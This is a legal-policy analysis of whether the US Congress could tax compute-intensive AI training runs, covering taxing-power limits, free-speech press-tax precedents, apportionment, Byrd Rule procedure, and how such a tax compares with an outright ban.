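A developer would first point out that the Supreme Court (2012) considered the insurance payment mild. If a legal right to pay were enough to make any charge a tax, Roberts would not have needed to discuss the amount. Under the steep tax, most developers would have to give up the run or lose $25 billion. No competent board would approve the payment, so the developer could fairly say that it had a choice in name only.

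If the taxing power had no limits, Congress could also use it to avoid the limits on the commerce power. Cooter and Siegel imagine that after the Court struck down a ban on guns near schools in *Lopez*, Congress had imposed a $25,000 "tax" on knowingly carrying one there, and raised it by $25,000 each time a person did it again. They doubt that the Court would have allowed this. A developer that trained models without selling them could likewise argue that if Congress can't ban its training run, it shouldn't be able to get the same result with a $30 billion tax.

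The government could distinguish the gun example, because that charge depends on knowledge and rises with each offense, while the steep tax does neither. But this difference would probably not satisfy a judge who thinks the Constitution limits what Congress can prevent. All the Justices in *NFIB* accepted that a charge can be too heavy to be a tax, and a charge that costs most developers six times their expected gain is an obvious candidate for that category.

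The steep tax probably has a better than even chance of being upheld if the official forecast shows a few developers paying it. Their payments would raise revenue, so a court could uphold the tax without deciding whether Congress can tax an activity out of existence. If the forecast shows nobody paying, the chance is lower, perhaps 50 percent, because the government would rely mainly on *McCray*, and people did pay the tax on colored margarine in that case.

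### What the safest draft gives up

The moderate tax is the safest of the three, but in the example it stops only four runs, while the steep tax stops eighteen. Those four are also the least valuable runs, and probably not the ones that worry Congress most.

Congress could raise the rate somewhat without losing this safety. At $40 per 10^18 FLOP, each run would owe $4 billion, and the fourteen developers in the middle would each keep $1 billion of their extra profit after paying the tax. That rate would raise $64 billion but stop no more runs than the moderate tax. Just above $50 per 10^18 FLOP, all fourteen would drop out at once. Real developers would differ more, so they would drop out more gradually as the rate rose, and Congress would have to guess how many would be left.

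A court might accept a tax that stopped well over half of all frontier runs. Cushman's upper estimate, which the Court never saw, was that the insurance payment would sway 79 percent of the people facing it. A tax that stopped the same share of twenty runs would stop about sixteen, but the other four could still produce models as dangerous as any that the tax had prevented.

Congress could remove nearly all doubt by copying the cap on the insurance payment. If the law limited the tax to half of the extra profit a developer made from crossing the threshold, paying would always make financial sense, so the tax would no longer stop any profitable run. Without such a cap, developers with the most valuable models would be the most likely to keep training and pay the tax. Their payments would help the government defend the tax in court, but their runs would probably also be the ones Congress most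 wanted to stop.

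## Which other constitutional limits would a training tax face?

Even if a court accepted a training tax as a real tax, developers could challenge it on other constitutional grounds, and their best argument would be free speech. The Supreme Court has struck down special taxes that fell on a few large newspapers, and a tax with a compute threshold would likewise fall on only a few large developers. The government would probably win if the tax did not depend on the content of models' output, but courts have not settled whether training a model is speech. Congress could avoid most of the other limits by drafting the tax carefully.

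### Taxes on newspapers

In 1934 Louisiana imposed a 2 percent tax on the advertising receipts of publications that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Only thirteen newspapers were that large, and nearly all of them opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. Long and the governor sent legislators a circular calling the measure "a tax on lying". Four other dailies with slightly smaller circulations owed nothing.

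In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's 2 percent tax on the advertising receipts of larger newspapers. Justice Sutherland compared it to the British newspaper taxes that began in 1712, which opponents called "taxes on knowledge" because they kept cheap papers from ordinary readers. He objected to the tax's design and apparent purpose rather than its rate, which was not ruinous. Newspapers still had to pay ordinary taxes.

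Minnesota's tax on paper and ink was harder to condemn, because there was no sign that the state wanted to punish its critics. The tax applied only to publications, and from 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each one used per year. Eleven publishers owed tax in 1974, on 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. The publisher of the *Minneapolis Star* and the *Tribune* paid $608,634, about two-thirds of the total. The tax rate was 4 percent, so the publisher must have used about $15 million of paper and ink.

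The publisher won a refund in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave two reasons. First, the state had singled out the press. Voters will resist a crippling tax that everyone has to pay, but a legislature faces little such resistance when it threatens newspapers with a special tax. Minnesota therefore needed a compelling goal that it could not achieve in any other way. Raising revenue did not justify the tax, because the state could have taxed businesses generally.

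O'Connor's second reason was that the exemption left so few papers paying that the tax looked like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers". Justice Byron White thought this reason alone was enough.

Arkansas charged sales tax on a general-interest magazine while exempting religious, professional, trade and sports magazines. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional, partly because whether a magazine owed the tax depended on what it printed.

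Arkansas did better in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), after it extended its 4 percent sales tax to cable television but left newspapers and magazines exempt. Justice O'Connor wrote that a tax on speakers is suspect if it singles out the press, targets a small group or depends on content. The cable tax did none of these. Arkansas taxed most goods and many services, and about 100 cable systems paid the tax.

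| Tax | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, advertising | 13 newspapers | Struck down |
| Minnesota, paper and ink | 11 publishers in 1974 | Struck down |
| Arkansas, magazine sales | 1 to 3 magazines | Struck down |
| Arkansas, cable television | About 100 systems | Upheld |

Justice Thurgood Marshall complained in dissent that the majority had not said how small a group was too small. The number of companies that could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP is probably closer to eleven than to 100.

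A low tax on smaller runs would not help much here. Suppose that under the two-rate schedule described earlier, with a higher rate of $100 per 10^18 FLOP, developers did ten training runs the size of the one for the largest Llama 3.1 model and one of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The large run would account for 99.6 percent of the tax, which makes the burden far more lopsided than under the Minnesota tax.

### Is training a form of speech?

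These cases would matter much less if AI developers were not speakers. A state can, for example, impose a special tax on a few steel companies without raising a First Amendment question.

Barthold (2026), writing for the advocacy group TechFreedom in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI developers are speakers. In his view, a developer exercises editorial control, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects training data, sets goals for the model's behavior and builds its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show. He also argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, so the First Amendment could protect a model's answers even if no human wrote them.

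In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett was unsure whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company asks an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and the system decides what is hateful. The same doubt applies to training. People choose the data and the goals, but an automatic procedure sets the model's hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody knows in advance what the model will say.

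The first court to consider whether chatbot output is speech did not decide the question. After her teenage son's death, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used. Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that the company claimed First Amendment protection, arguing in part that its users had a right to receive the output. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. Lyons (2026), who thinks many outputs are protected, reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the parties later settled.

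The free speech group FIRE had urged an appeal. It warned in FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. Higher courts may have to decide soon, because one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?*

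In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court treated the order as content-neutral because it targeted what the program did when someone ran it. That reasoning suits a training tax well, because hardly anyone reads a model's parameters to learn what a programmer thinks, and Congress would be worried about what the finished model could do.

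The government could also argue that training is only computation, and that any speech comes later. The Minnesota case weakens this argument. Paper and ink are not speech either, but the state lost because only publishers had to pay its tax on them. If nearly all models above the threshold are used for conversation, a court could treat a tax on computation the same way.

### Defending a tax on operations

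The best defense is that the tax does not depend on content. A developer would owe the same amount on a model trained on Shakespeare as on one trained on protein sequences if both used the same number of operations. When a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content, courts usually ask whether it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, similarly argues that what matters is a regulation's purpose and how its enforcement would affect speech.

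In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but it still allowed Congress to single out one platform with about 170 million American users. Congress was worried that China could collect those users' data, a concern unrelated to what they posted. The government would cite the case to show that Congress may single out a few companies if they pose a special danger. Developers would answer that the Court relied heavily on China's control of TikTok, and that no foreign adversary controls OpenAI.

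If a court applied the stricter test from *Minneapolis Star*, Congress would still have a better reason for its tax than Minnesota had. Minnesota wanted money, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. Preventing a catastrophe is a more compelling aim, and a general business tax would not achieve it. Developers would argue that safety tests or security rules could prevent a catastrophe while burdening less speech, so Congress should collect evidence that these measures are not enough.

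This defense works better for a steep tax than for a moderate one. A judge might doubt that the moderate tax described earlier, which stopped only four of twenty runs, did much for safety. But the more evidence the government offers that a tax is needed to stop training, the more easily developers can argue that the tax is really a prohibition.

Congress could easily weaken the tax's First Amendment defense by adding exemptions. If it exempted models trained for medicine or education, a developer's tax would depend on its model's subject, just as a magazine's tax depended on its subject in Arkansas. Complaints about politically biased chatbots in the committee report would damage the defense even more. *Grosjean* suggests that motive can matter when a tax affects speech, although courts ignored motive in the margarine and firearms cases.

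A flat charge would also be risky. In the 1940s the Court struck down flat license fees on people who sold religious literature door to door, and O'Connor explained in *Minneapolis Star* that such fees restrained speech in advance by making payment a condition of speaking. The approval tax, which charges $20 billion for any unapproved run, would face the same objection, and so would a rule requiring developers to deposit the full tax before training starts.

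The tax's reporting requirements could raise a separate free speech claim. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case. A requirement to describe training data would be harder to defend than a requirement to report the number of operations, which is the sort of fact tax returns have always required.

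The speech challenge would probably fail against a tax based only on the number of operations. The small number of taxpayers is the main reason for doubt.

### Property, geography and exports

Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population, a rule that would be unworkable for a tax on computing. Suppose two states have equal populations, but one has 100,000 AI chips and the other has 1,000. Each state would have to pay the same total, so the rate per chip would be 100 times higher in the second state.

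A tax on training avoids the Constitution's requirement that direct taxes be apportioned among the states by population, because training is an activity. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, based on profits that the companies had not paid out. The majority described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property, and put taxes on activities and transactions in a different category. An annual tax on owning chips would look more like a property tax, and so might a tax on computing capacity that applied whether or not a company used its chips.

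Taxes on activities must be "uniform throughout the United States". A single national rate on training would meet this requirement even if nearly all training happens in a few states. Congress can sometimes also treat regions differently. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the Court upheld an exemption from an oil tax for some wells in northern Alaska because Congress had neutral reasons, such as the harsh climate and high drilling costs. A lower rate for data centers in Ohio would also need a neutral reason, which would not include winning an Ohio senator's vote.

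Congress also may not tax "Articles exported from any State". This clause could matter when an American data center trains a model for a customer in Japan. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Court held that Congress could not apply a general tax on foreign insurance policies to policies covering goods being exported. But the clause does not bar ordinary taxes on making goods for export. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Court upheld a tax on the manufacture of "filled cheese" (cheese made with added fat), even though the cheese was made for export.

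Training resembles making the cheese, so the developer would owe the tax wherever its customer was. The risk would come from taxing the transfer of the finished model. If Congress let developers pay later, as suggested earlier, it should specify that they owe the tax for training and that release or sale only sets the payment date. Courts might decide that a model sent over the internet is not an "article", but Congress doesn't need to rely on that.

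### Who may set the rate

A fixed rate and threshold would soon become outdated, so Congress might want to let an agency adjust them. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) makes this fairly safe from constitutional challenge. Phone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor customers, schools and libraries. The commission sets the share every quarter, and it was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The challengers argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress must set a numerical limit on how much an agency can collect, but the Court upheld the system.

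The Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's power, and that the same test applies to taxes. The law required the commission to collect enough to support the subsidies. Justice Elena Kagan read this as both a minimum and a maximum, since the commission could not collect more than it needed.

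An instruction to set the training tax "as high as public safety requires" might pass this test, but it would have no clear maximum, and it would sound like an order to prohibit training. A formula would be safer. Suppose officials find that training methods have improved by a factor of *g*, so that the same abilities need only 1/*g* as much compute. The law could tell them to make two changes:

new threshold = old threshold / *g*

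new rate = old rate × *g*

Under the steep tax of $300 per 10^18 FLOP above 10^26 FLOP, a developer owes $30 billion for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If *g* is 2, an equally capable model now needs only 10^26 FLOP. The threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the rate rises to $600 per 10^18 FLOP. The new run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP over the threshold, so the developer still owes $30 billion.

A private laboratory could estimate *g*, because the Court also allowed a private company to prepare the figures for the phone fund. But the agency would have to review the estimate and make the final decision. Since three Justices dissented, Congress might want to cap the rate in the statute.

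### A president acting alone

A president could not impose the tax without Congress. In 2025 President Trump put tariffs on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Six Supreme Court Justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone and that a law letting officials regulate something does not by itself let them tax it.

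Three of the six also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the president needs clear permission from Congress to take steps of great economic importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

On this reasoning, a law that told an agency to "regulate" frontier AI would not let it charge developers per FLOP. Congress would have to authorize the tax explicitly. The president may have more power to forbid than to tax, since the emergency act lets him prohibit some transactions involving foreign interests. Roberts considered a tariff different in kind from a prohibition. A president could still raise the price of imported chips under a separate trade law that mentions duties, after a national security investigation.

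The opinion also contains support for arguments on both sides about a prohibitive tax. Roberts cited *Sonzinsky* for the point that taxes may serve regulatory ends, but he called raising revenue "the defining feature of a tax".

### If the charge is a punishment

If a court decided that the charge was a penalty but upheld it under the commerce power, a developer could challenge it under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), about a man who tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was legally his, and he could have taken it out of the country if he had reported it. The Court held, 5–4, that the government could not keep all of it, because a punishment may not be "grossly disproportional" to the offense.

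It is hard to say how a court would apply this to AI. A developer that owed $30 billion would argue that its training had hurt nobody, and the government would point to the risk. The earlier example put the expected harm from a run at $10 billion, a third of this charge. Judges generally defer to Congress about how serious an offense is, but they would have little basis for checking such an estimate. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause protects corporations.

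The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination would cause less trouble. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), which overruled *Kahriger* on this point, the Court let a gambler refuse to register for the federal gambling tax. On the same day, in *Haynes v. United States*, it let a man charged with possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun use the same defense. The registration rule applied mainly to people who had obtained their guns illegally, so registering meant confessing. The Court left both taxes in place, but the government could no longer punish people who properly claimed the privilege.

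Reporting a training run could be self-incriminating only if a state or Congress banned the same training, and even then the privilege against self-incrimination would hardly limit the tax. Corporations have no such privilege, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Court held that an executive must hand over company records even if they incriminate him personally. An individual who trained a model alone could claim the privilege, but few individuals could pay for 10^26 FLOP. For those few, Congress can do what it did with the firearms law after *Haynes*, when it barred prosecutors from using registration information against the person who supplied it for offenses committed earlier or at the same time. The Court upheld the revised law in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

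## What would a tax gain and lose compared with a ban?

A tax could pass the Senate with fewer votes than a ban, and developers would usually have to pay it before they could challenge it in court. The voting advantage is weakest for a prohibitive tax, because the Senate's budget rules favor taxes that raise money. A ban would do more to stop the most valuable training runs, since developers couldn't make them legal by paying.

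### The Byrd Rule

Budget reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, in which the House and Senate tell certain committees to change spending or revenue. The committees then write a bill that the Senate can debate for only 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it. Congress has enacted 23 such bills since 1980, on average 152 days after the resolution (Gorman 2025, *The Reconciliation Process*).

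Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget, and keeping it then takes sixty votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes six kinds of extraneous provision. The two that matter most here are provisions that don't change spending or revenue, and provisions that do but whose change is "merely incidental" to their effect on policy. By 2022 senators had raised 83 objections under the rule and won 73 of them at least in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*.

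The 2025 fight over silencers shows what the Byrd rule allows. The House voted to remove silencers from the National Firearms Act and cut their tax to zero, according to Halbrook's *Removing Silencers from the NFA* (2025). The Senate's version also covered short-barreled rifles and shotguns. On June 27 the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, concluded that deregulating the weapons would need sixty votes, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule* (2025). Overnight the Senate put back only the tax cut, according to the gun lobby NRA-ILA's *U.S. Senate Adds Pro-Gun Tax Relief Language Back into Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

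The parliamentarian had made the same distinction in 2015 over the health insurance mandate. Repealing it and a similar mandate for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian thought this was small compared with a policy that covered some 270 million people. The Senate could, however, cut the payment for not complying to zero.

The same distinction between rates and rules would apply to a training tax. Requirements for reports and meters would probably survive if the government needed them to collect the tax, but a power to veto unsafe models would not. Stating that Congress is relying on the commerce power as well as the taxing power, and that training remains legal, would help the tax in court, but senators could object to both statements. The Senate has treated findings and policy statements as extraneous before. A separate reporting duty based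 on the commerce power would also be at risk because it would raise no money by itself.

### Would a tax that raises nothing qualify?

A tax with an official revenue estimate of zero would probably fail the first test. Under a 1993 precedent, a provision can pass this test if the estimators are sure it will change revenue but can't say by how much. The low initial rate suggested earlier, which might raise $38 million a year, would solve the problem of a zero estimate.

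It would not solve the second one. If $147 billion was incidental to the insurance mandate, $38 million would look incidental to ending frontier training. The parliamentarian also objected that Congress had designed the mandate to change people's behavior, which is the purpose of a prohibitive tax.

The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* describes a change in a tax rate as obviously budgetary, and identifies the hard cases as provisions that affect revenue but also make significant policy changes. By that standard, the moderate tax in the earlier example, which would raise $16 billion, would have a good chance of passing the test. The steep tax might also pass if the estimators expected two developers to pay $60 billion.

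In 2022, Congress used reconciliation to pass a tax that was estimated to raise no revenue. Supporters of a training tax could cite it as a precedent, but that tax enforced Medicare's drug price negotiations, which were meant to reduce Medicare spending, and a training tax would not be tied to any such savings.

The parliamentarian only advises, and the senator or vice president presiding over the Senate makes the ruling. If the presiding officer ignored the advice and allowed the tax, opponents would need sixty votes to overturn the ruling. A determined majority could therefore pass even a prohibitive tax this way, but doing so would weaken a rule it might want later.

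A tax must also meet the Constitution's requirement that "Bills for raising Revenue" start in the House. This is easy to satisfy, because the Senate can amend a House bill heavily. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax that the Senate had substituted for the House's inheritance tax. In *Sissel v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2014), an appeals court held that the requirement did not apply to the insurance payment, because raising revenue was not its main purpose. The government could say the same of a prohibitive tax that started in the Senate, but it would probably avoid that argument because it would also be defending the charge as a real tax.

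### The votes after November 2026

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Wyden is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax bills. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by Akin, a law firm that advises on such taxes, notes that voters backed limits on data centers in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November. Some Republicans are also interested. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has proposed a 100 percent tax on the state and local incentives that large AI data centers receive. That prohibitive rate would end the subsidies but would not apply to training. Akin expects Congress to start with narrower measures, such as ending federal tax breaks.

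Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House for an override. A ban would need only four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, so the filibuster isn't the main obstacle to either measure while Trump is president.

The procedural advantage of a tax would therefore matter most under a president willing to sign one, probably after January 2029. Akin considers it a serious possibility that Democrats will control the presidency and both chambers of Congress by then. If they did so with fewer than sixty senators, they could pass a moderate training tax without Republican votes but would still need some to pass a ban.

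### Pay first, sue later

A developer facing a ban could ask a judge to block it before it took effect. The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 usually prevents this for a tax because it forbids suits "for the purpose of restraining the assessment or collection of any tax." The developer would have to pay the tax and then sue for a refund.

The Anti-Injunction Act applies if Congress calls the charge a tax, even if a court would later disagree. In 1922, the Supreme Court struck down the child labor tax in *Drexel*. The same day, in *Bailey v. George*, it ruled against an employer who had sued to stop that tax without paying it first. In *NFIB*, by contrast, Congress had called the insurance payment a penalty, so opponents could sue before anyone owed it. Congress should therefore label a charge on training compute a tax.

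Rules attached to the tax are easier to challenge early. CIC Services advised companies on insurance arrangements that the IRS suspected were often shams. An IRS notice required such advisers to report the arrangements, which CIC said would cost it more than $60,000 a year. An adviser who failed to report could owe a $50,000 penalty, which the tax code treats as a tax, and could go to prison for up to a year if the failure was willful. The government said CIC should challenge the rule by breaking it, paying the penalty and suing for a refund.

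The Supreme Court unanimously let CIC sue at once in *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), which Tax Notes reprinted as *Supreme Court Holds Anti-Injunction Act Didn't Bar Notice Challenge* (2021). Justice Kagan gave three reasons: reporting had its own costs, CIC was several steps away from owing anything, and it should not have to risk prison to sue. She added that if Congress had taxed the arrangements themselves, CIC would have had to pay before suing, even if the tax was mainly meant to discourage them.

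On this reasoning, a cloud company could probably sue immediately over a duty to report its customers' training runs. A developer reporting its own runs would be less certain of being allowed to sue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the answer might be different for taxpayers, who already have the information and whose reports help determine what they owe.

A developer that objected to the tax itself would have to pay it first, because the U.S. Supreme Court (1960) held in *Flora v. United States* that a taxpayer must pay the full bill before suing for a refund. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2021), an IRS office that speaks for taxpayers, describes an exception for taxes that divide into separate transactions or events, which lets a taxpayer pay for just one event and sue. A developer that owed the tax on five runs could probably pay for one, but the steep tax on a single run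 of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would still be $30 billion.

Waiting for the refund would be expensive too. If the developer borrowed the $30 billion at 10 percent and the government later returned it with 4 percent interest, the developer would lose $1.8 billion a year, or $5.4 billion over a three-year lawsuit. Most developers in the earlier example expected only $5 billion in extra profit from the larger model, so they would lose money even if they were certain to win.

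A developer could bring a much cheaper test case by barely crossing the threshold. On a run of 1.0001 × 10^26 FLOP, the steep tax would be $3 million. The government would reply that a developer that had easily paid $3 million had a weak case for calling the tax a prohibition. If no developer trained above the threshold, there would be no tax to refund, and the courts might never rule on it, as they never ruled on the tax on matches. Congress could make this fairer by letting developers contest the bill in the Tax Court before paying, as it does for the foundation taxes described earlier.

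### What happens to a developer that trains anyway

Under a ban, the government could ask a judge to stop a training run, and could punish the developer whether or not the run caused any harm, whereas under a tax it would be collecting the tax the developer owed.

| What the developer does | Under a ban | Under a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a large run | A court can stop it | Nothing is due yet |
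| Trains and pays | Illegal | Legal |
| Reports the run but has no money to pay | Illegal | Owes a debt; the government can seize assets |
| Could pay but willfully refuses | Illegal | A crime, with up to a year in prison |
| Hides the run to evade the tax | Illegal | A crime, with up to five years in prison |

The third row describes a gap that could be serious. A company with $2 billion could spend it on a training run, owe $30 billion in tax, publish the model, and go bankrupt. The government could seize the company's computers but could not take back copies of the model. Congress could reduce this risk by making parent companies and large investors liable for the tax, but a ban would let the government act before the model existed.

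### Runs that would go ahead

The most valuable runs would go ahead under a tax, and how much that matters depends on which runs are dangerous. In the earlier example, the steep tax stopped eighteen of twenty runs. If each run had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the tax would cut the total risk from about 2 percent a year to 0.2 percent. But if the two most valuable runs each had a 1 percent chance and the others each had a 0.01 percent chance, the tax would cut the risk only from about 2.2 percent to 2 percent. The second case seems closer to what supporters of a ban fear.

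A tax would do even less to restrain the federal government. If the Defense Department hired a company to train a model, the company would add the tax to its price, and the money would go back to the Treasury. Congress would probably exempt such projects, as it exempts government agencies from the firearms transfer tax. Congress might exempt them from a ban too, but it could instead write a ban that covered them, or refuse to fund them.

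Training could also move abroad. President Trump raised a version of this problem on November 20, when he told reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then immediately added that they could do so but would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no details and admitted he hadn't yet told his officials. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he promised "tremendous penalties" at the same event. Trump wants the data centers in the United States and has shown no interest in reducing training. He can't impose the tax without Congress.

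Congress could tax American companies on training they do abroad, because the Supreme Court has allowed it to tax citizens' foreign income since *Cook v. Tait* (1924). It could also tax American sales of access to models that foreign companies trained. It couldn't tax chip exports to those companies, but it could restrict those exports. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers in other countries.

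A ban would need similar measures, but it might be easier to turn into an international agreement, because countries that agreed to a training tax would also have to agree on a rate. If the United States charged $300 per 10^18 FLOP above the threshold and another country charged $100, a developer could save $20 billion on a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP by training there.

### How long each would last

A later Congress could cut the tax by a simple majority in the Senate, while repealing a ban would normally take sixty votes. Congress has already cut the tax on silencers by a simple majority. Smith (2026), the congressman who wrote the 2025 bill, boasts in *Working Families Tax Cuts Delivers a Massive Win for the Second Amendment* that Republicans cut that tax even though every House Democrat voted no.

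Congress would be especially tempted to cut a prohibitive tax, because a lower rate would raise more money. If the tax had stopped all twenty runs in the example, replacing it with the moderate tax would bring in $16 billion a year. A Congress looking for money could count the resulting $160 billion over ten years as new revenue, and the rate cut would have little trouble with the Byrd Rule.

Supporters of a ban also object that companies would take a tax to mean that dangerous training is acceptable at a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, provides some evidence that a charge can have this effect. When daycare centers in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. The lateness continued after the fine ended. That fine was only about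 $3, so the study provides little evidence about whether a $30 billion tax would deter training. It is more useful as a warning about a moderate tax, which might make a developer feel less responsible for the risk because it had paid.

### Using a tax alongside a ban

A tax can replace a ban if Congress wants fewer large training runs and can accept that some will go ahead. If Congress thinks a single run could be catastrophic, the tax works better supporting a ban than replacing one.

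Congress could combine the two by banning training above a high threshold and taxing training below it. For example, it could ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and apply the moderate tax between 10^26 and 10^27. A developer would owe up to $9 billion as it approached the ban, and officials would learn from its tax reports that it was getting close. No run would be both banned and taxed, so the tax would avoid the main problem from *Constantine* and *Kurth Ranch*.

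The fallback tax, which would take effect only if a court struck down the ban, would be most useful against people who train models without selling them. Congress could put the ban and the tax in the same bill. Because of the ban, that bill would need sixty votes in the Senate, so the Byrd Rule would not restrict how Congress wrote the tax. Developers that had defeated the ban in court would then have to pay the tax before challenging it.

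Congress would have difficulty deciding when the tax should start. If a trial judge blocked the ban only for the developers that had sued, a tax on those developers alone would look like a punishment for suing. Congress could wait for a final Supreme Court ruling, but the developers that had sued could train untaxed in the meantime.
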